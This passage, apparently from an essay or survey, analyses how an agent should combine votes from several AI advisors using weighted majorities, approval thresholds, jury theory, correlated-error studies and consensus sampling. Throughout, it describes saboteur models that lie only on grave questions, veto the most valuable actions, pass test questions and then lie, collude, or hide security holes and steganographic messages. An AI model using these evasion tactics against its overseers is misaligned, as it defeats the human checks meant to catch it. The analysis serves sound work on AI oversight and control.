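Shapley and Grofman add that if one answer is more likely before the vote, the agent should keep the same weights but require a larger majority for the less likely answer. Suppose only one proposed action in 17 is safe, so the odds are 16 to 1 against. If each advisor is right 80% of the time, a two-vote lead for "safe" makes the odds even. The action is 20% likely to be safe after a 4–3 vote for "safe" and 80% likely after a 5–2 vote. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) also accounts for the decision maker's preferences and derives when a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted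 vote or a larger majority is best.

Weights can also give a patient saboteur more power. The earlier saboteur, who lies about only five grave questions in a hundred, has a record of 95%. If the other six advisors are honest and each 80% accurate, the saboteur's vote weighs slightly more than two of theirs combined. On the 95 ordinary questions, weighting raises the pool's accuracy from 98.3% to 99.8%. On the five grave ones, weighting lowers accuracy from 90.1% to 65.5%, because at least five of the six honest advisors now have to be right.

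### Reliable majorities that look divided

As a pool of advisors grows, its majority becomes more reliable, but its members also become more likely to disagree. Sasahara and colleagues call a vote split if each side gets at least two votes. With 20 independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the vote is split on about 61%. Unless the advisors are always right, the probability of a split approaches 100% as the pool grows.

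Sasahara and colleagues compared how quickly the probabilities of a split vote and of a correct majority approach 100% as advisors are added. With *n* advisors of accuracy *p*, the probability of a near-unanimous vote shrinks roughly like pⁿ, and the probability of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ. These rates are equal when *p* is 0.8. Below that accuracy, the probability of a near-unanimous vote shrinks faster, so a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. If a coin toss settles ties, this first happens with 6 advisors at an accuracy of 0.6 and with 14 at 0.7. It never happens at 0.8 or above.

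The agent cannot use these pool sizes to decide when to stop adding advisors, because the majority can be correct even when the vote is split. With 14 advisors, each with an accuracy of 0.7, the vote is split and the majority is correct on 89% of questions.

### What a split vote tells the agent

If all the advisors are independent and have the same accuracy *p*, opposing votes cancel out in pairs, and only the margin *d* matters. The majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). At an accuracy of 80%, the majority in a 4–3 or 51–50 vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single advisor, while the majority in a 5–2 vote is right 98.5% of the time. An agent is therefore right to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one from the same pool.

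The margin of a vote cannot show whether the advisors are reliable. Seven advisors who are each right 20% of the time split 4–3, 5–2 and 6–1 exactly as often as seven who are each right 80% of the time, but their majorities are nearly always wrong.

Saboteurs can also change what the margin of a vote indicates. Grofman and colleagues describe two voters who are each right 80% of the time and a third who is always wrong. If all three agree, they must be wrong. The table below extends this example to seven advisors. The last column assumes the saboteurs see the honest votes first and vote for the right answer whenever they cannot make the wrong one win.

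| Vote | Majority right if all seven are honest | Majority right if two saboteurs always vote wrong | Majority right if two saboteurs vote wrong only when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 99.99% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 6–1 | 99.9% | 0% | 98.5% |
| 5–2 | 98.5% | 86.5% | 0% |
| 4–3 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 0% |

With either pair of saboteurs, the majority is right 73.7% of the time overall. But a 6–1 vote is certainly wrong with one pair and almost certainly right with the other, so an agent that doesn't know how its saboteurs behave cannot safely judge an answer by the size of its majority.

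## Unanimity, vetoes and approval thresholds

An agent can decide in advance how many approvals an action needs, so that it does not have to guess how saboteurs will vote. Under a *k-of-n rule*, it acts only if at least *k* of its *n* advisors approve, and otherwise takes its default action. With seven advisors, a majority vote is a 4-of-7 rule and unanimity is a 7-of-7 rule, which gives every advisor a veto.

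Suppose first that honest advisors never err and that *f* of the advisors are adversarial. Only the adversaries approve a bad action, so it gets at most *f* approvals, and the rule is certain to block it if

k ≥ f + 1.

All n − f honest advisors approve a good action, so the adversaries cannot stop it if

k ≤ n − f.

A threshold can meet both conditions only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, or n ≥ 2f + 1, so the honest advisors must be a majority. With three adversaries among seven advisors, only a threshold of four works. With two adversaries, thresholds of three, four and five all work. With four adversaries, blocking every bad action requires a threshold of at least five and passing every good one requires at most three, so the agent cannot guarantee both.

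With *n* advisors, a threshold of *k* approvals blocks bad actions despite up to *k* − 1 adversaries and passes good ones despite up to *n* − *k*. These two limits always add up to *n* − 1, which is six for a pool of seven, so each additional approval required lets the agent withstand one more adversary who pushes bad actions through, but one fewer who blocks good ones. Under unanimity, one honest, accurate advisor can block every bad action, but one adversary can also block every good one. If a single approval is enough, any honest, accurate advisor can get good actions passed, and any adversary can get bad ones passed.

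A saboteur who vetoes everything is easy to notice, but a more careful one can veto only the most valuable actions. If honest advisors wrongly reject 10% of good actions, a saboteur who rejects the best 10% has the same error rate but does far more damage.

### Honest mistakes

High approval thresholds can block good actions even without saboteurs, because honest advisors make mistakes. Suppose each honest advisor approves a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The table shows what seven advisors let through if all are honest, and if two are saboteurs who approve every bad action and reject every good one.

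| Approvals needed | Good actions approved, all honest | Bad actions approved, all honest | Good actions approved, two saboteurs | Bad actions approved, two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 1 in 367 | 91.9% | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 1 in 5,666 | 59.0% | 1 in 117 |
| 6 | 85.0% | 1 in 156,250 | 0% | 1 in 2,174 |
| 7 | 47.8% | 1 in 10 million | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |

When all advisors are honest, raising the threshold from four approvals to five blocks few additional good actions and makes bad approvals about 15 times rarer. Raising it from six to seven blocks more than a third of all good actions. If honest advisors are right only 80% of the time, requiring unanimity lets just 21% of good actions pass. With two saboteurs, a threshold of six or seven is worse than never acting, because only bad actions can pass. These figures assume that advisors make errors independently, and shared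 mistakes would make bad approvals more common.

### The cost of each error

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out which threshold is best for a committee whose members share the same aim but judge imperfectly. The answer depends on how many of the proposals are good and how much each kind of error costs. If a share α of proposals are good, a good one gains z₁ and a bad one loses z₂, these combine into a single number:

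β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁).

The ratio β is the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones if the committee approved everything. When β is 1, approving everything breaks even.

Let p₁ be the probability that a member approves a good proposal and p₂ the probability that the member approves a bad one. Exactly *k* approvals out of *n* multiply the odds that the proposal is good by

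(p₁/p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The best threshold is the smallest *k* for which this number exceeds β. For seven advisors with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the number is 9 for four approvals, 729 for five and 59,049 for six. A majority of four is therefore best if β is between 1/9 and 9, five approvals are best up to 729, six are best up to 59,049, and unanimity is best only above that.

Suppose half the proposed actions are good, and a bad one does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the agent has seven advisors who are each right 90% of the time, it should require five approvals. If they are right only 80% of the time, it should require six. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, when both kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the members become more accurate and as the committee grows. At 90% accuracy, the agent in this example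 needs 5 approvals out of 7, 12 out of 21 or 52 out of 101, so approvals must outnumber rejections by three in each case.

Lawmakers have long set thresholds according to the harm an error would do. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, where a majority of one was enough to acquit but a conviction needed a majority of two.

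Sah and Stiglitz's formula assumes a committee with no hostile members, so an agent with hostile advisors can go wrong by using it. With two saboteurs in the pool and a β of 100, the five-approval rule passes 59% of good actions and 0.86% of bad ones. The losses from the bad actions outweigh the gains from the good ones, and no other threshold does better than never acting. With this pool, the five-approval rule is worth using only if β is below about 69.

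### Asking the advisors in turn

An agent that requires unanimity can stop asking as soon as one advisor says no. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation that works this way a *hierarchy*, because each level evaluates only the projects that the level below approved. In their *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as one unit approves it, so each unit evaluates only the projects that earlier units rejected. The hierarchy reaches the same decisions as a unanimous committee, and the polyarchy reaches the same decisions as a committee that needs one approval, but both usually need fewer evaluations than those committees.

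With seven advisors who each approve a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, a hierarchy consults 1.1 advisors on average about a bad action and 5.2 about a good one, while a committee always consults all seven. A polyarchy consults 1.1 about a good action and 5.2 about a bad one, but it approves 52% of bad actions, so it suits agents that can tolerate mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy is the slowest of the three to approve projects, because its evaluations happen one after another, and that a project can lose value during the delay, as in a patent race.

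### Advisors who take the rule into account

The analysis so far assumes that advisors vote according to their own judgment whatever the threshold. Sah and Stiglitz found that members would choose to do so if each is more likely than not to be right about both good and bad projects. But they compared this only with voting against one's judgment, not with ignoring one's evidence and always voting the same way.

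Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring unanimity can lead jurors to vote against their own evidence. Suppose a jury convicts if all its members vote "guilty" and acquits otherwise. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes "guilty". If the others vote according to the evidence they saw, their agreement is a strong sign of guilt, so a juror who saw signs of innocence has good reason to disregard those signs. But once every juror reasons this way, a "guilty" vote is no longer strong evidence of guilt. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors who saw signs of innocence vote "guilty" part of the time.

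The effect can be large. Suppose seven jurors each have evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. An equation in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) implies that a juror who saw signs of innocence still votes "guilty" 68% of the time. The table compares the verdicts under four thresholds.

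| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 6.4% |
| 7 | 12.5% |

If the jurors had voted as they saw the evidence, unanimity would have convicted only one in 78,000 innocent defendants, but it would have acquitted 79% of the guilty, compared with 37% in equilibrium. Duggan and Martinelli proved that as the jury grows, the probability of error approaches zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. In this example, a very large jury under the unanimity rule still convicts about 16% of innocent defendants.

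The main criticism is that real juries work differently. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds mistrials and communication among jurors to the model. In 49 US states, as Povilonis (2026) notes, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a divided jury hangs. A lone "guilty" vote can then turn an acquittal into a hung jury. Each juror therefore also has to consider the case in which everyone else votes "innocent", and this offsets the pressure to vote "guilty". Coughlan proved that with either feature, voting as one sees the evidence is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

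Communication helps because a single non-binding straw vote can reveal everything the jurors know, if each has only one piece of evidence for or against guilt. Duggan and Martinelli doubt that real jurors can share subtle impressions so completely. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, presents a model in which rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. But Feddersen, interviewed in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), thought that unanimity promotes discussion less well than some people had assumed.

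The problem arises only with advisors who know the threshold and care about the outcome. An agent could keep the threshold secret, or ask for everyone's evidence before the vote. But the straw vote works because the jurors all want the same verdict. In a mixed pool, it also lets saboteurs try to mislead the honest advisors before the real vote.

### When agreement is suspicious

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than divided approval if someone may control all the advisors. On Dewan's reading, the Sanhedrin guarded against this by freeing any defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. In Dewan's model, there is a probability λ that someone controls the entire bench, which then convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. A single dissent is good evidence that nobody controls the judges, which makes the other judges' votes to convict stronger evidence of guilt.

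For seven advisors with 80% accuracy, the same calculation shows that a 7–0 approval is weaker evidence of safety than a 6–1 approval if there is more than about a one in 5,200 chance that someone controls all seven and makes them approve everything. Suppose that chance is 1%, and the action was as likely to be safe as unsafe before the vote. It is then 99.9% likely to be safe after a 6–1 approval, 98.5% after a 5–2 approval and only 95.6% after a 7–0 approval.

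Dewan argues that discarding unanimous verdicts also deters capture, because they are the easiest verdicts to force. This argument is less convincing for a pool of AI models, where whoever controls all seven can make one object with no extra effort. Dewan adds that the rule does not protect against a packed constitutional court, which a standing majority controls without needing unanimity.

### Unanimity among hypotheses

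A learning algorithm can apply the same rule to its own hypotheses. Suppose a shelf holds any weight up to some unknown limit. It has held 30 kg and collapsed under 80 kg, so the limit could be anywhere in between. All the hypotheses that fit these data imply that 20 kg is safe and 90 kg is not, but they disagree about 50 kg. The algorithm therefore gives an answer for 20 kg and 90 kg and abstains on 50 kg.

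*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) calls this the unanimity principle and applies it to learning what sentences mean. The algorithm never gives a wrong answer if the true hypothesis is among those it considers and the data contain no errors. The true hypothesis is like the one honest, accurate advisor, whose veto alone stops every wrong answer.

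No algorithm that is certain never to be wrong can abstain less often than one that answers whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree. If two of them disagree, either might be true, so any answer might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits this result to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who called the task *perfect selective classification*.

How often the algorithm has to abstain depends on how much each case reveals about the others. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes this using the *star number*, the largest number of cases such that, for each one, some hypothesis could be wrong about it and right about all the rest. For the shelf it is two, because only the heaviest weight known to be safe and the lightest known to be unsafe matter. If the weights arrive at random and the algorithm learns the right answer each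 time, it abstains at most about 28 times in a million questions. If any action might be a trap and testing one reveals nothing about the others, the star number is infinite, and the algorithm may have to abstain on a large share of questions forever. An agent that never sees how the actions it declines would have turned out also learns nothing from abstaining.

Errors in the data break the guarantee, because one wrong label can eliminate the true hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the remedy of eliminating a hypothesis only if it makes more errors than the best one. The algorithm is then very likely, but no longer certain, to keep the best hypothesis.

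### When refusing does harm

A veto protects the agent only if the default action is harmless. During the San Francisco power cut, the default for Waymo's robotaxis was to wait for confirmation, and waiting did harm. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, if never acting is worse than approving everything, the best approval threshold can be less than a majority.

Suppose seven advisors, again with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, judge whether to evacuate a building after an alarm. One alarm in a hundred is a real fire, and a needless evacuation does a ten-thousandth as much harm as a missed fire. That makes β about 0.01, and the best threshold is three votes to evacuate. The agent then misses one fire in 5,666 and evacuates needlessly after 2.6% of false alarms. Requiring unanimity would miss 52% of fires. If two of the advisors were saboteurs who denied every fire, the three-vote rule would miss one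 fire in 117, and unanimity would miss all of them.

If seven advisors vote on whether to evacuate or stay, requiring three votes to evacuate is the same as requiring five to stay. With two options, a veto over one is therefore the power to impose the other, so an agent has to decide which option should need fewer votes. For example, it can set a low threshold for stopping a machine and a high one for starting it, although a saboteur could then keep the machine idle.

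A jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit avoids favouring either verdict, but it needs a third outcome for when its members disagree. An agent can likewise respond to a split vote by gathering more evidence. In a fire, however, gathering evidence means staying in the building, and so does the longer deliberation that makes Chan and colleagues' committees more accurate. Such an agent needs a deadline, and it must decide beforehand what to do if its advisors still disagree by then.

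## When advisors make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that honest advisors err independently. Two advisors have *correlated errors* if they are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if they erred independently. The usual measure, *r*, is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Correlation reduces how much a pool knows. If *r* is the average correlation over all pairs of *n* advisors, the *effective number of advisors* is

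n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of advisors is the number of independent advisors whose share of wrong votes would vary from question to question as much as the actual pool's does. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For seven advisors with an *r* of 0.4, it gives 7/3.4, or about 2.1. Twenty-one such advisors are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.46. The effective number stays below 1/*r*, which is 2.5 here, however large the pool is.

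Advisors can make correlated errors without communicating. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, consider repeated answers from a single AI model. The answers do not influence one another, but their errors are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. If the model's accuracy varies across questions with an average of p̄, the correlation is the variance of that accuracy divided by p̄(1 − p̄).

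The same formula applies to an earlier example, in which honest advisors are right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight but only 10% of the time on the eighth, where the evidence is misleading. Their accuracy averages 0.8 with a variance of 0.07, so *r* is 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44. Seven of them are equivalent to 1.9 independent advisors, which is why their majority did much worse than a majority of seven independent advisors.

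### Nine models worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine AI models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

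| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority's predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The majority fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what Kohli predicted by simulating independent votes from judges with the same error rates. Kohli calculated those rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, so the shortfall already allows for people, too, finding some items harder. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one if they had been independent.

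Many of these items may have no clear answer. Of the 51, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

People's errors were less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and it is somewhat biased in their favour because their own majority defines the right answer.

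Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy with better weights. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the majority's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from agreement alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the three datasets and RewardBench, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

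Weights of this kind help little because they are the same for every question. They can favour a judge who is usually right, but they cannot identify which judge is right on a particular question. When all nine judges make the same mistake, no weighting of their votes can correct it.

The 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law had the same difficulty. Their average accuracy was 75%. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 84% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the difficulty of some of the hardest questions to information that all the models lacked, such as a court ruling too recent for their training data or the text of a resolution that the question mentioned but did not include.

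### The error that remains in an infinite pool

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied how shared errors limit majority voting and change the best approval threshold. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject factual claims, computer programs, solutions to maths problems, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions.

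In the basic model, each advisor gives a proposal a score and approves if the score falls below a cutoff. One part of the score is the same for every advisor and might reflect a shared misconception, while the other is particular to each advisor. The *latent correlation* ρ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part.

As the pool grows, the individual parts cancel out and the common part remains. If each advisor is right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the majority of an infinite pool is still wrong with probability

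Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For pairs of openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that value, seven advisors who are each right 80% of the time have a majority that is right about 85% of the time, and an infinite pool reaches only 86%. The correlation varied widely between pairs. Over the range that covers the middle 90% of them, an infinite majority would keep between 21% and 90% of a single advisor's error.

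The latent correlation ρ describes the advisors' scores, so it differs from the *r* in the formula for the effective number, which describes their votes. For advisors who are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37, close to what Kohli measured.

Asking one model several times helps very little. The latent correlation between repeated answers from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote over three such answers was hardly better than a single answer.

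Li and Hai then tested whether an agent could do better by adjusting its approval threshold. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half the items and measured the resulting losses on the other half. They varied the relative loss from approving a bad proposal, the ratio β in Sah and Stiglitz's formula, from a quarter to four. On a scale where never approving anything gives a loss of 100, a simple majority gave a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on the relative loss, as if errors were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77.

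Most of the gain came from considering the consequences of errors, which an agent can do without measuring any correlations. But correlation matters more when a bad action is very harmful. In an earlier example, a bad action did 100 times as much harm as a good one did good, and an agent with seven independent advisors, each right 80% of the time, did best to require six approvals. Suppose instead that on 40% of questions all seven advisors repeat the same report, which is right 80% of the time. They then unanimously approve 8% of bad actions, so even requiring seven approvals does more harm than never acting.

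### Why separate work produces the same errors

Engineers met this problem long before it arose with AI models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with one another.

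The programs were very reliable. Across a million tests, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities also failed together, so studying at the same university does not explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

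The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

AI models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models in the first group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Even after accounting for such links, more accurate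 models made more similar mistakes. An agent that picks the best available models may therefore get advisors whose remaining errors overlap more.

Flawed answer keys can exaggerate these figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got "wrong". On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 models and found that removing suspect answers changed little. The models still tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions.

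### When unanimity is a warning

If advisors share errors, a larger margin can add little to the agent's confidence, or even reduce it. The table compares three pools of seven honest advisors, each right 80% of the time overall. In the second pool, one question in eight is misleading, as described above. In the third, all seven repeat the same report on 40% of questions and judge independently on the rest. Safe and unsafe actions are equally common.

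| | Independent errors | Misleading questions | Shared report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of advisors | 7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Majority right overall | 96.7% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Right after a 4–3 vote | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Right after a 5–2 vote | 98.5% | 87.4% | 98.5% |
| Right after a 6–1 vote | 99.9% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Right after a 7–0 vote | 99.99% | 87.5% | 84.8% |

In the third pool, a single dissent proves that the advisors are not all repeating the report, so a 6–1 vote is much better evidence than a 7–0 vote. The reasoning resembles Dewan's account of the Sanhedrin, but here nobody has captured the advisors.

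*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to police line-ups. It used figures from earlier experiments, a 52% chance that a witness picks out a guilty suspect and a 13% chance that a witness picks out an innocent one. It also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is badly run, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect, and falls to about 59% when ten do.

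When an agent wants near certainty, even a very rare shared failure can account for most of the remaining risk. Encryption software checks whether a number is prime by repeating a test that wrongly passes a composite number at most one time in four. A composite number should therefore pass 64 tests with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But all 64 tests run on the same computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, within a month, a chance memory error will make the program accept composite numbers. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times as large as 2⁻¹²⁸, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

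Gunn and colleagues conclude that an agent facing such failures needs an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. With seven advisors, this could mean acting on five or six approvals but investigating further after seven. But if the advisors were independent and each right 80% of the time, an agent that treated seven approvals as a refusal would reject the 21% of good actions that all seven approve. A saboteur could also make such an agent reject a good action by joining six honest advisors in approving it.

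Whether unanimity is worse than a near-unanimous vote depends on how advisors fail. In Gunn and colleagues' main examples, the shared failure is either absent or severe. In Li and Hai's basic model, the common influence varies by degree. A unanimous vote is always the strongest evidence in that model if errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals, but it can be weaker than an 8–1 vote if errors are more correlated on bad ones. Li and Hai measured nearly equal average correlations between models from different families, at about 0.58 and 0.60.

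Agreement among Kohli's nine judges was still a good sign, but a much weaker one than agreement among independent judges would have been. On MNLI, the majority was right on 91% of unanimous items, 79% of those with one dissent and about 65% of those with two. Independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items. An agent with such a pool should still trust a 9–0 verdict more than an 8–1 verdict, but expect about one unanimous verdict in eleven to be wrong.

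### How much diversity helps

Company and model family are the easiest differences to see when choosing advisors, but they are a poor guide to which advisors will make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs within a family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of only 1.9, below the average of 2.1 for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs within and across families after accounting for ability and subject.

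Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Even when diversity reduces correlation, the benefit may be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading each one's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

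Their formula explains why. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors, *r*, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with *r* still at 0.36, reduces that share to 6.8%. An agent that chooses a less accurate advisor for the sake of variety can therefore end up with more shared errors.

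Changing how the agent asks has had mixed results. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. But Li and Hai found that reasoning reduced the correlation among openly available models in most subjects. They found no clear change among eight leading commercial models, though few pairs gave usable estimates.

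Choosing advisors by how they err is more promising, because it doesn't rely on labels such as company or family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models selected for diversity with similar groups that were not. On seven benchmarks, the diverse groups' majorities gave 14.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 15.4 for the other groups when both answered the same number of questions. When the groups answered only if at least four models agreed, the difference was too small to be clear.

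Mixing model families helps more with some tasks than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team of five small models beat each of its members at rough numerical estimates. But mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on questions with a single right answer.

More diverse advisors could still help. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5, but advisors that different are hard to find. People may add more variety than another company's model, though Kohli leaves open whether mixing people and models would lower the correlation. An agent can also look for advisors who rely on different evidence, such as an engineer who inspects a bridge and another who reviews its design.

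### Shared error and collusion

If seven advisors give the same wrong answer, they may be conspiring or they may share a misconception, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Gunn and colleagues note that a line-up can be biased intentionally or by accident, and their calculation is the same either way. But conspiracies and shared misconceptions call for different precautions.

Colluding advisors have to coordinate, so an agent can make collusion harder by keeping them apart and not telling them how it will count their votes. These measures don't prevent mistakes that the advisors all learned beforehand. Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case, because each is generated without seeing the others, yet their errors are almost perfectly correlated. Test questions with known answers are good at exposing shared errors, because honest advisors have no reason to hide them.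 They can miss collusion, since colluders can answer the test questions correctly and lie later.

A limit on the number of saboteurs does not protect against shared error. Even with no saboteurs, a rule that requires five approvals out of seven can let a bad action through if five advisors make the same mistake.

A saboteur can lie on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage, but shared errors are not targeted this way unless an adversary chooses the questions. In the encryption example, an attacker who supplies the number can pick a composite number that is especially hard to detect. Similarly, someone who knows a misconception that all seven advisors share can propose an action they will misjudge, without corrupting any of them.

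## Consensus sampling: answering only where several models agree

An agent can count votes only if its advisors choose among the same few answers. If it asks seven AI models to write a program or draw a cat, it will get seven different results, even if all of them are good. Inspecting the results may not help either, because a model can hide a security hole in working code or a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (*steganography*). Cryptographers have proved that some messages can be hidden so that no efficient test detects them.

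Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing the probabilities that several models give an answer, instead of comparing their answers. A generative model samples its answers at random, and an agent that runs the model can calculate the probability of any particular answer. If one model was likely to produce a particular picture and the others almost certainly would not have, the agent has reason to reject it. In a talk with the same title, Adam Kalai (2025) points out that people can't take part, because nobody can state the probability that they would have drawn a particular picture of a cat.

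The method grew out of work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split a training set so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. If each model outputs a different memorised text half the time, the combined model outputs neither. Kalai and colleagues extend this idea to larger groups of models that include hostile ones.

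### The algorithm

The agent first chooses two numbers. It assumes that at least *s* of its *n* models are safe, without knowing which, and it allows itself *R* attempts. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one of the *n* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *n* models gives to this answer, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
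3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest by the average of all *n*, and return the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

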